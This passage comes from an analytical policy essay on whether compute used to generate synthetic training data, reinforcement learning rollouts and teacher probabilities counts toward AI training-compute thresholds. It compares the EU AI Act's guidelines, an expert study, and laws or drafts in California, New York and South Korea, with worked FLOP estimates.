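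The compute used for generation is probably growing relative to the compute used for training updates, most clearly for agents. The evidence is weakest for the leading closed models, whose developers publish neither figure.

### Models near the threshold

For most models, adding generation would not change whether they pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The base model of Tülu 405B is already at four times that level. The models trained on SYNTH are so far below it that they would stay under even at AlphaGo Zero's ratio of generation to update compute, which is 540. Counting generation can change the result only for models whose updates are below the threshold by less than the compute that generation adds. At phi-4's ratio of one quarter, those are models with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of updates. At a ratio of one tenth, the range starts at 9.1 × 10^24.

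Three of the open models above are under the threshold if only their main training counts:

| Model | Updates (FLOP) | Generation needed to reach 10^25, relative to updates | What that would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.5 times | 8 trillion tokens from a teacher with 540 billion active parameters |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 times | An average of 1.4 million tokens for each of 100 million rollouts |
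| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 times | 56 tokens written for each of 500 billion kept, by a teacher with 100 billion active parameters |

None of these conditions looks likely. Trinity Large would need a rewriting model many times larger than the method calls for, and Beam's rollouts would have to be longer than the model's million-token context window. GLM-4.5's teacher would have to discard more than 98 per cent of its output. The table leaves out updates in later stages. Including them would bring Beam somewhat closer to the threshold, but probably not across it.

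A mid-sized model distilled from a very large one is a more plausible candidate. The student in the earlier example has 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and its updates take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it learned from a teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, a teacher with about 245 billion active parameters would bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, even if the developer discarded no tokens. The developer could stay below the threshold by using a smaller teacher, or by using the large one for only part of the training.

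## What does EU law count, and why did its expert advisers recommend otherwise?

The AI Act sets a threshold for training compute but barely explains how to calculate the total. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) falls into a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Commission assumes under Article 51(2) that a model has such capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation" used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP, but no article defines that phrase.

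Recital 111 comes closest to defining the cumulative amount of training compute. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. According to recital 111, the cumulative amount covers whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The legislators therefore meant at least some of the compute used to generate synthetic data to count. They didn't settle whether this includes compute used to generate discarded samples, data that another company made, or data that anyone can download.

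Most of the detail is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who counts differently takes a legal risk.

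### What the Commission counts

The European Commission generally wants developers to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It considers listing every method unfeasible because methods change too quickly. Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates always counts. If the model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the developer also counts the compute for the forward passes that generated the data, including discarded samples. In the earlier example, all 100 samples count because the developer needed them to find the best 10. A developer who merges existing models, or starts from another model's parameters, also counts the compute used to train those parameters.

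The annex also lists compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including experiments in data generation that fail and whose results the developer discards
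- training the parent model (the teacher) in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's outputs
- repeating calculations during training to save memory.

The compute used to generate discarded samples counts, but the compute used for discarded experiments doesn't. The difference seems to be whether anything from the batch reached the model. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on 10, the other 90 still count. If it finds all 100 useless and rewrites its prompt, none of them count. On a strict reading, keeping a single solution from a bad batch would make the whole batch count. This distinction can affect a lot of compute. For the SYNTH dataset, more than 40 per cent of the chip-hours spent on generation went to development.

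The annex leaves some other cases open. It excludes the compute used to train reward models but doesn't address the compute used to run them. Grading data with a large reward model can take more compute than generating it. Grading helps to select data but doesn't produce any, so it doesn't clearly fall under the rule for synthetic data. It seems to count under the general rule, because better selection makes a better model. The annex also doesn't mention reinforcement learning rollouts by name, but they seem to count under either rule because they are usually private data that a model generates for its own training.

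Developers may use any estimation method as long as they believe the true total is within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They are also expected to document their method and assumptions. A developer could therefore report a total just under 10^25 FLOP in good faith when the true total was almost 1.3 × 10^25.

For many models, the compute used to generate synthetic data is smaller than that margin. At phi-4's ratio of one quarter, a developer who left generation out would understate compute by 25 per cent of the reported figure, which is within the margin. But the margin allows for uncertainty in an honest estimate, so it wouldn't excuse a developer who knowingly left generation out.

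### A narrower count for the lower threshold

The guidelines also contain a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. Developers of such models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. For this threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

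The same model can therefore have two official totals. If the developer keeps one in ten synthetic samples, the student in the earlier worked example has a total of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the lower threshold and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP for the higher one. A much smaller student, with 5 × 10^22 FLOP of updates, would stay under the lower threshold even if generating its data took 10^24 FLOP.

The narrower count may be a concession to small developers. The Commission wanted a test simple to check, because many companies have to apply it. Missing a few models also matters less at the lower threshold, which is only indicative. A model below it still qualifies if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

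### The experts' two questions

For the 10^25 threshold, Erben and colleagues recommended a count much closer to this narrow one. Their study came from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool also gave input on the guidelines. The study's editors state that it represents its authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

The study calls its approach inclusion by default. All compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model counts. For unclear cases, the developer asks two questions:

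1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

The compute counts if the answer to either question is yes, and not otherwise. Despite the name, the compute for most synthetic data is excluded by default, because the answer to both questions is no for text that another model wrote in advance.

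Rollouts pass the second test because the model in training writes them and they reflect its current abilities. The study counts AlphaGo Zero's search for the same reason. It also counts the compute for soft labels (a teacher model's probabilities over the possible next tokens) because they are tied to one training process and hard to reuse. Ordinary text from a teacher is different because a developer can reuse it for any other model.

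The study would also exempt techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for it. It bases this figure on measurement error. Taking the geometric mean of the hardware and architecture estimates reduces the average gap from a factor of 1.4 to about 18 per cent, which the study rounds up. Phi-4's synthetic data would be right at the limit, since generation compute equal to a quarter of pre-training compute is a fifth of the two combined.

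The case for this approach is strongest if the threshold only has to identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend. An approximate compute total is enough for that. Developers plan their models years ahead and want a definition that won't change midway, and each technique that counts adds record-keeping. If a capable model falls below the threshold because the compute used to generate its synthetic data doesn't count, the Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk.

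That safeguard is weak because the Commission must first find out about the model. Counting generation compute puts the burden on the developer to come forward and contest the classification, while excluding it leaves the regulator to find the model. The choice between the rules depends partly on whether the developer or the regulator is better placed to correct a mistake.

### The same trace, counted or not

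Under the study's approach, the total can depend on which model wrote a piece of text. Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters trains on a 10,000-token solution to a maths problem. The study counts the 6 × 10^14 FLOP used to write the solution if the model wrote it itself during reinforcement learning, but not if a different model of the same size used the same compute to write an identical solution.

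The Commission's approach avoids this difference but creates another one. It counts the solution whichever model wrote it, unless the solution is publicly accessible.

| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts by the model in training | Counted | Counted if private |
| A teacher's probabilities for each token | Counted | Probably counted if private |
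| Private text from another model | Not counted | Counted |
| Published text from another model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Samples rejected from a private batch | Mostly not counted | Counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training the teacher | Not counted | Not counted |

Erben and colleagues don't apply their own distinction consistently. In the preference step for Tülu 405B, they treat all the answers as reusable and leave them out of the count, including those that Tülu wrote itself. Yet they would count text that a model wrote for itself during reinforcement learning. The difference is whether the model writes the text before a round of training or during it, which isn't always clear because many developers generate a large batch, train on it for a while and then generate another.

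For Tülu, the study counts a pass in which a frozen copy of the model assigns probabilities to the answers, which are useful only for training that model. By the same logic, soft labels should count only some of the time. A teacher model's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student's state, so a developer can save them and train several students on them. The study's second question would exclude these soft labels, although its list of examples includes them. Counting soft labels fits the logic better when the teacher scores text that the student has just written, as in the last stage of training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

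### Does it matter that data can be reused?

Erben and colleagues exclude reusable text mainly because it resembles human-written text. A company can generate it long before training starts, keep it for years and use it for models that did not exist when it was written. The researchers see this as creating a dataset, which is separate from training a model. Nobody counts the work of writing Wikipedia toward a model's compute. Two models could learn equally well from equally good solutions, one set written by a mathematician and the other by an AI model, yet counting generation would raise the total only for the model trained on the AI-written set. It is also difficult to tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic, let alone which model wrote them.

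The guidelines don't discuss this argument, but the European Commission can answer it simply by citing recital 111, which names synthetic data generation and makes no exception for reusable data. Erben and colleagues concede in their section on synthetic data that their recommendation has to be "tempered" by the recital. This seriously weakens the study as a reading of the current law, though not as advice on what the law should be. If a rule excluded all reusable text, the recital's example would cover little more than rollouts and soft labels.

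The comparison with human writing is also weaker for a measure of computation than for a measure of data quality. The legislators chose to count operations on chips, and a mathematician writing training data doesn't perform any. Including generation in the total will therefore always add compute for synthetic data but not for human writing, just as making parts by machine adds to a factory's electricity use and making them by hand does not.

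Reusability seems to make no difference to capability, because a student model learns the same amount from a solution whether or not other models could learn from it too. If anything, data that improves many models is more valuable than data that improves only one. Reusability does make it harder to decide how much compute to count toward each model. When ten models train on one dataset, it isn't obvious whether to count all of the generation compute toward each model or only a tenth of it. That is a good reason to want a rule for dividing the compute, but it doesn't show that none of it should count.

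There is a better case that dependence on the model's state matters for capability. When a model generates its own training data, the developer can concentrate on problems the model solves only some of the time, from which it can learn the most. This could make a rollout more useful than a solution from elsewhere. But the argument only supports counting rollouts, and gives no reason to think that a strong teacher's text contributes nothing. Developers would be unlikely to generate trillions of tokens of such text if it contributed nothing.

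The Commission's stated reason for exempting public data is also about bookkeeping, since such data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the public internet. The Commission doesn't suggest that a model learns less from published text, so the exemption departs from its own general rule of counting everything that contributes to capabilities.

### Discarded samples

Erben and colleagues' next objection is that there's no consistent amount of compute per synthetic example, because it can vary almost without limit. A developer might keep the best of 10 generated answers or the best of 100, and the second method takes ten times as much compute to produce one example.

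That is true, and as the worked example showed, it can determine whether a model passes the threshold. The Commission addresses this by counting what the developer actually generated. No standard amount per sample is needed, because a developer who generates its own data can look up how many tokens it produced.

Extra samples usually improve the best answer, but with diminishing returns. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution and the grader is perfect, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 about 2.5, so ten times the compute adds about one standard deviation. With a poor grader the gain is smaller still, and the Commission's compute total then rises with the developer's inefficiency. Ordinary training has the same problem, since a badly designed run also uses extra FLOP, and nobody proposes to deduct them.

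The study doesn't apply this objection to search. It counts all the compute that AlphaGo Zero used to explore continuations before each move, even though the developers could have changed the amount of compute behind each training example by raising or lowering the number of continuations.

The Commission counts rejected rollouts, but the study's annex excludes outputs that never feed into an update of the final model. In the customer-service run by Gill and colleagues, counting the attempts at tasks that the researchers dropped could make the generation total up to 2.5 times as large. The Commission's approach is easier to apply because developers only need to know what the model generated, not what happened to each attempt afterwards.

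### Buyers and makers of data

Erben and colleagues also warn against artificial distinctions between companies that generate synthetic data and companies that acquire it. Both train on the data and benefit in the same way. If only the company that generated the data had to count the compute used to make it, a company could lower its own total by paying a supplier to run the same model on the same prompts.

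This is a good principle, but a regulator can satisfy it by counting generation for neither company or for both. The European Commission's rule counts it for both, at least on paper. The rule depends on whether the data is publicly accessible, not on who generated it, so a company that buys a private dataset has to count the forward passes used to generate it. In practice, the buyer may not know the size of the teacher model or how many samples the seller rejected.

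The study's own rule also falls short of the principle, because it can treat making data differently from buying it. If one company trains a model by reinforcement learning, it might sell the successful rollouts to another company, which uses them to fine-tune its own model. Under the study's rule, the compute used to generate the rollouts would count for the seller but not for the buyer. That difference may be defensible, since the seller's model also learned from the rollouts as it produced them.

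Of the three reasons, equal treatment of developers who buy synthetic data and those who make it is the strongest practical argument against the Commission's position, because a rule that buyers can't follow accurately will treat the two groups differently however it is worded. The other two reasons support careful accounting more than they support excluding the compute used to generate the data.

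### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The Commission had acknowledged the buyers' difficulty a few months earlier. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a draft for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft already counted activities "directly feeding into" training and gave synthetic data generation as the example. It excluded research, prototyping and small test runs before the main pre-training run.

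The draft had no exemption for public data. The AI Office would, however, have let developers who buy synthetic data, or generate it with a model they didn't develop, use reasonable estimates and document their method, because they may be unable to calculate the compute and may not know the rejection rate. The final annex omits this provision, so these developers have to rely on the 30 per cent margin that applies to everyone. A developer who doesn't know the size of the model that generated the data can easily be wrong by more than that.

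The final version is more lenient than the draft for developers who train on downloaded datasets, but it makes the duty explicit for those who generate their own data and select heavily from it. The draft mentioned filtering only as a complication, whereas under the final annex all 100 samples count. The final version also added exclusions for training distillation parents and reward models.

The Commission also relaxed other parts of the draft, including the rule that approximations were presumed valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. It raised the lower threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after deciding that several of its reference models were research projects and not typical of the models that the Act should cover. It made the text less clear when it replaced active parameters with total parameters in the formula for training compute.

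### Revisions and enforcement

The Commission can change the counting rules more easily than it can change the Act. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It also warns that the list of exclusions may change. In May 2026, its website still had the July 2025 version of the guidelines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, had other aims, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as simpler implementation and less overlap with existing rules.

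There is more pressure to change the threshold than the counting rules. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. By then, experts and EU governments had asked for the threshold to be updated, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

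Changing what counts can have the same effect as moving the threshold, but only for some developers. For the student in the worked example, leaving out the compute used for generation would be like raising the threshold fourfold. A developer who uses only human-written text would see no change. If the only aim is to regulate fewer models, raising the threshold would treat developers more evenly.

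Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff.

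The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. No dispute over how a developer counted synthetic data seems to have become public. Some cases could not have arisen yet, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

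## What do laws and bills outside the EU count?

California, New York and South Korea all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Neither American law mentions synthetic data. South Korea has drafted a broader rule that would count all computation related to training, with an undefined exception. In all three places, developers have to work out from general wording whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

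### The federal order behind the number

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the order did not count synthetic data and just added pre-training compute to post-training compute. But the order's text set a threshold number of operations without listing which ones counted, so leaving out synthetic data was the usual interpretation rather than a requirement.

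The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule of September 2024 came closer to a definition, describing training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Rollouts are arguably part of such a process. A teacher model generating text for another model isn't learning, so the compute used to generate most synthetic data probably wouldn't have counted. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. The department again used a threshold of 10^26 operations in a January 2025 framework restricting exports of closed models' parameters, but moved to rescind the framework that May.

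*Beyond Training* lists the order, the AI Act and an emerging, non-statutory British code as not addressing inference (running a trained model). This is only partly right for the AI Act, because the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, which is inference.

Members of Congress proposed several frontier AI laws in 2026, including the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. None had passed into law by early December, so American developers still have to look to the states for a definition of what counts.

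### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the same unit as the executive order but also lists some of the compute that counts. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total must include compute "for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model.

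This arguably covers synthetic data. American courts often read "include" as introducing examples rather than a complete list, so data generation could count even though it isn't listed. Computing *for* a training run is also broader than computing *in* one. In the ordinary sense of the words, it includes running a teacher model for a month to write text for a particular pre-training run.

The case against counting synthetic data generation is probably stronger. The definition covers the computing power with which a model "was trained", and every activity on the list changes a model's parameters, while generating data does not. California's legislators could also have copied recital 111 of the AI Act, which already included synthetic data generation. A developer who left out the compute a teacher model used to generate text would have a good defence.

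SB 53 applies the threshold to companies as well as models. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. If one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^24, the fine-tuned model is a frontier model, but the second company doesn't seem to be a frontier developer. The same wording would make it hard to count the compute a data supplier used to generate synthetic data, even if such compute counted in principle.

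A wrong compute total has fairly mild consequences for a smaller company. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

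By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of "frontier model" in light of new technology and accepted international standards. Both considerations could favour counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, since developers now use more of it and the EU already counts it. But the department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Generation compute fits all three criteria poorly, because it depends on how many samples the developer rejects and on logs that only the company running the teacher model has. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to make them.

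### Does "reinforcement learning" include the rollouts?

SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which of its operations count. On a narrow reading, only the gradient updates count, because the law describes reinforcement learning as a modification to an earlier model, and only the updates change the model. Rollouts are forward passes, the same computation the model runs when it answers a customer, and they often run on separate chips.

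The broad reading, which includes the rollouts, fits the law's wording better. The law refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which can't happen without rollouts because they are the attempts the model learns from. The law also doesn't limit this computing to parameter updates, though such a limit is easy to write. For its lower threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

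The choice matters most when generation takes most of the compute. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then spends 4.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If generation takes 89 per cent of the reinforcement learning compute, as it did for the customer-service agent that Gill and colleagues trained, the updates take about 5 × 10^24 operations.

| Reading | Reinforcement learning counted | Total | Above 10^26? |
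|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Updates and rollouts | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 | Yes |

If the developer instead spends the same 4.5 × 10^25 operations on short answers and trains once on every token, generation takes a quarter of the compute and the updates take the remaining 3.4 × 10^25. The total is then 1.04 × 10^26 even on the narrow reading, so the model crosses the threshold on either reading. Under the narrow reading, a developer who trains agents on long tasks would therefore have a lower total than one who spends the same compute on short questions. A legislature worried about dangerous capabilities seems unlikely to want that result.

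If the broad reading counts the attempts because reinforcement learning needs them, it should also count running the model that grades them. A literal reading would also count the integer operations of an ordinary program that tests the model's code, although there would rarely be enough of them to matter.

Fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions differs from reinforcement learning because a developer can fine-tune on text that already exists, while reinforcement learning requires generating rollouts during training. The most natural reading of SB 53 therefore counts the compute used for rollouts but not the compute another model used to write text in advance. Erben and colleagues recommended a similar approach to the European Commission, although California's rests on a single sentence and the legislature may not have intended it.

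Rejection sampling falls in between. For example, a model might answer each question 16 times and then train on its best answer. The model is learning from its own attempts, but many developers would call this fine-tuning. Whether the compute used to generate the other 15 answers counts could depend on what the developer calls the method.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators first tried a different approach, which avoided counting generation. Under the original RAISE Act, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model qualified as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model produced from such a model by "knowledge distillation" also qualified if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute, however few operations the distilled model's own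 training took.

The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or a larger model's output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This covered ordinary text as well as token probabilities, and there was no minimum amount of it. But the definition had several gaps:

- A teacher of the same size as the student, or smaller, did not count.
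- A student clearly weaker than its teacher might not have "similar" capabilities, and the bill didn't say how to compare them.
- The teacher had to qualify by the first route, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered.

The $5 million limit was low. If an NVIDIA H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold. But the bill defined compute cost as covering only the "final training run". At those rates, training the student in the earlier worked example would cost about $3 million. If one sample in ten were kept, generating its data would cost at least another $9 million. The student would have stayed under the limit because the definition excluded the cost of generating data.

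The clause's reach was also limited, because the bill's duties fell only on "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up that distilled one $6 million student model from another company's model would have had no duties. The clause mainly stopped companies that already built frontier models from treating their smaller, distilled versions as exempt.

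A January 2026 bill (New York State Senate, 2026) removed the RAISE Act's distillation clause by repealing the whole article and substituting one that defines a frontier model in California's words. The new article also drops the $100 million cost test and uses a $500 million revenue test to identify large companies instead. Pozza, Scott and White, of the law firm Wiley, describe the result as the final version of the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's stated findings don't mention distillation, and New York seems to have dropped the clause as part of a general alignment with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also presents the changes as an alignment with California.

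Counting the compute used to generate training data would be a poor substitute for the lost clause. Even if the developer keeps only one generated sample in ten, the student model in the worked example reaches only about a tenth of New York's threshold. A distilled model whose own training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would need 19 times as much compute for generation to reach the threshold.

### South Korea

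South Korea's draft rule is the broadest of the three. The AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the decree's threshold is a "cumulative compute" of at least 10^26 operations. The safety duties apply to a system above the threshold only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

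South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has issued non-binding guidelines on calculating the compute total. The law firm BKL reports that they cover when to assess the total, which components to include and how to calculate them. In 2026 the ministry drafted a notice that would be binding.

The software trade group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, responded to that draft in August with *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The Korean version quotes the draft's main provisions. Under them, cumulative compute includes all computation related to training, "including data preprocessing and fine-tuning", but a developer may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance.

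The compute used to generate most synthetic data would probably count under this wording. Having a model rewrite web pages before pre-training is easy to describe as preprocessing. Writing new documents is harder to describe that way, but it is still computation related to training. Rollouts should count for the same reason.

The exception leaves it unclear whether rejected samples count. A developer that generates ten solutions and keeps the best could argue that the other nine improved nothing, since the model never trained on them. The ministry could answer that the developer needed all ten to find the best one, which is the European Commission's reasoning. A run ten times the size of the earlier worked example would use 2.7 × 10^25 operations for updates and 8 × 10^25 for generation. Counting every sample gives 1.07 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Counting only the tenth that the developer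 kept gives 3.5 × 10^25.

BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a material contribution. BSA has a commercial interest in a narrower rule, but this complaint is fair, because developers on either side of the question would need to know what the exception covers.

The Korean total also carries over when one company modifies another's model. If a company substantially modifies a model and brings it within the rules, that company takes on all the safety duties, while the original developer may have none. BSA objects that the company making the change may know little about how the original model was trained. If preprocessing counts, that company would also need to know how much compute went into the original data before it could tell whether its own fine-tuning had pushed the total over the threshold.

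None of this is settled. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to review the Act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test. BSA has asked the ministry to hold back the notice until the group has done so.

| Instrument | What counts by name | Generation compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Nothing specified | Not mentioned | Revoked in January 2025 |
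| California, SB 53 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Rollouts probably count; a teacher's text probably doesn't | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Training operations; cost of the final run | Not mentioned, but a separate clause covers distilled models | Replaced in 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
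| South Korea, draft notice | All computation related to training, including preprocessing and fine-tuning | Probably counts; rejected samples uncertain | Draft, August 2026 |

### How Epoch AI counts

Policymakers and researchers often take training compute figures from Epoch AI's public estimates. Epoch AI adds together pre-training and post-training compute and leaves out what it calls ancillary uses, such as generating synthetic data. Because it treats reasoning training as part of post-training, rollouts seem to belong in its totals, but text generated by a separate teacher model does not.

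This convention makes sense for a database that covers many companies, because developers rarely publish figures for generation, and including it would add a guess to many of the estimates. The convention is also close to the likely reading of SB 53, but it fits the EU threshold less well. At phi-4's ratio of one quarter, a model with private data and a listed total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would look comfortably below the EU threshold, but the European Commission's method would put its total at about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

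## Does counting generation make the total a better guide to capability?

A compute threshold is only a first filter, so a total that is wrong by a third does no harm if the models that warrant closer scrutiny still exceed the threshold. Counting generation makes the total a better guide only if it helps identify those models.

Counting generation can only raise a model's total, so it can push more models over a fixed threshold but cannot remove any. Lowering the threshold does the same without extra record-keeping. Counting generation is therefore worth the extra record-keeping only if the models it adds are more capable than those a lower threshold would add.

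The student in the earlier worked example has 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of updates and 8 × 10^24 FLOP of generation. Suppose another model learned only from human text and has 5 × 10^24 FLOP of updates. If generation counts, the student is above the EU threshold and the human-text model is below it. If only updates count and the regulator lowers the threshold, the human-text model crosses it first. Which order better reflects the models' capabilities depends on how much the student gained from its teacher's text.

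### The case for counting

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. A count of pre-training alone therefore missed very little. Developers have since moved compute into reasoning training, synthetic data, distillation and models that grade other models' answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited one such grading model, a "universal verifier", for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A total that leaves out these uses of compute covers a shrinking share of what makes a model capable.

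Compute spent on samples that never become training text can still improve the student model, as AlphaGo Zero's search did. Many reinforcement learning methods also train the model on failed attempts, making the actions in them less likely.

A partial count also gives developers a reason to move compute into whatever the count omits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this argument about pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies pace themselves by that measure. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan worries companies under such a limit would train smaller base models much harder with reinforcement learning. A total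 that counts only training updates would create a similar incentive to use more compute to generate and select data.

### Equal operations, unequal gains

The objection is that a total counts every operation equally, although operations differ greatly in how much they improve a model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1-Zero correctly answered about 10 per cent of the questions on the 2024 AIME at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. That training took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

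If generation made up between 25 and 89 per cent of the reinforcement learning compute, as in the cases described earlier, a total that counted only updates would have risen by 2 to 15 per cent. With the rollouts included, it would have risen by 20 per cent. Counting the rollouts makes the total a better guide to capability, but a regulator who looked only at the total would still think that very little had happened.

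OpenAI's o1 is a similar case with weaker evidence. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, which it thinks o1 was built from. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. Epoch AI argues that the compute used to turn GPT-4o into o1, probably less than a tenth of what GPT-4o's pre-training took, would have barely changed the scores if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training. But o1 may not have been built from GPT-4o, and some of the gain comes from testing o1 in a setting where it reasons at length before answering.

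Kaplan's figures cover more models and a broader range of tests. They use Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Radar Digital cautions in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that the index scores come from different test configurations, a difference that matters more when comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's than when comparing models from the same company.

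If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each had more reinforcement learning than the one before, a total that includes that training's compute would rank them correctly by capability. Pre-training compute alone would probably rank them about equally. But the total would probably still rank GPT-4.5 above o3, because OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pre-training.

A regulator could give each kind of compute its own weight, but the right weight changes with the amount. Counting each operation of reinforcement learning ten times would make R1-Zero's total 2.5 times the plain sum. It would make the total 5.5 times the plain sum for a model that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, although the last operations of such a long run probably teach the model much less than the first. The value of reasoning training also depends on the base model and the grader. Epoch AI concludes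 that researchers don't yet understand these contributions, or how they interact, well enough to build a reliable measure.

The paper still accepts thresholds as a rough filter, and it expects the developers who use the most compute to keep producing the most capable models. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. These points are a good answer to small errors. They work for an error as large as R1-Zero's only if the threshold is far enough below the level at which models become dangerous that a sudden jump in capability doesn't matter. Where the threshold is set therefore matters at least as much as which operations count toward it.

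### Does more generation compute make better data?

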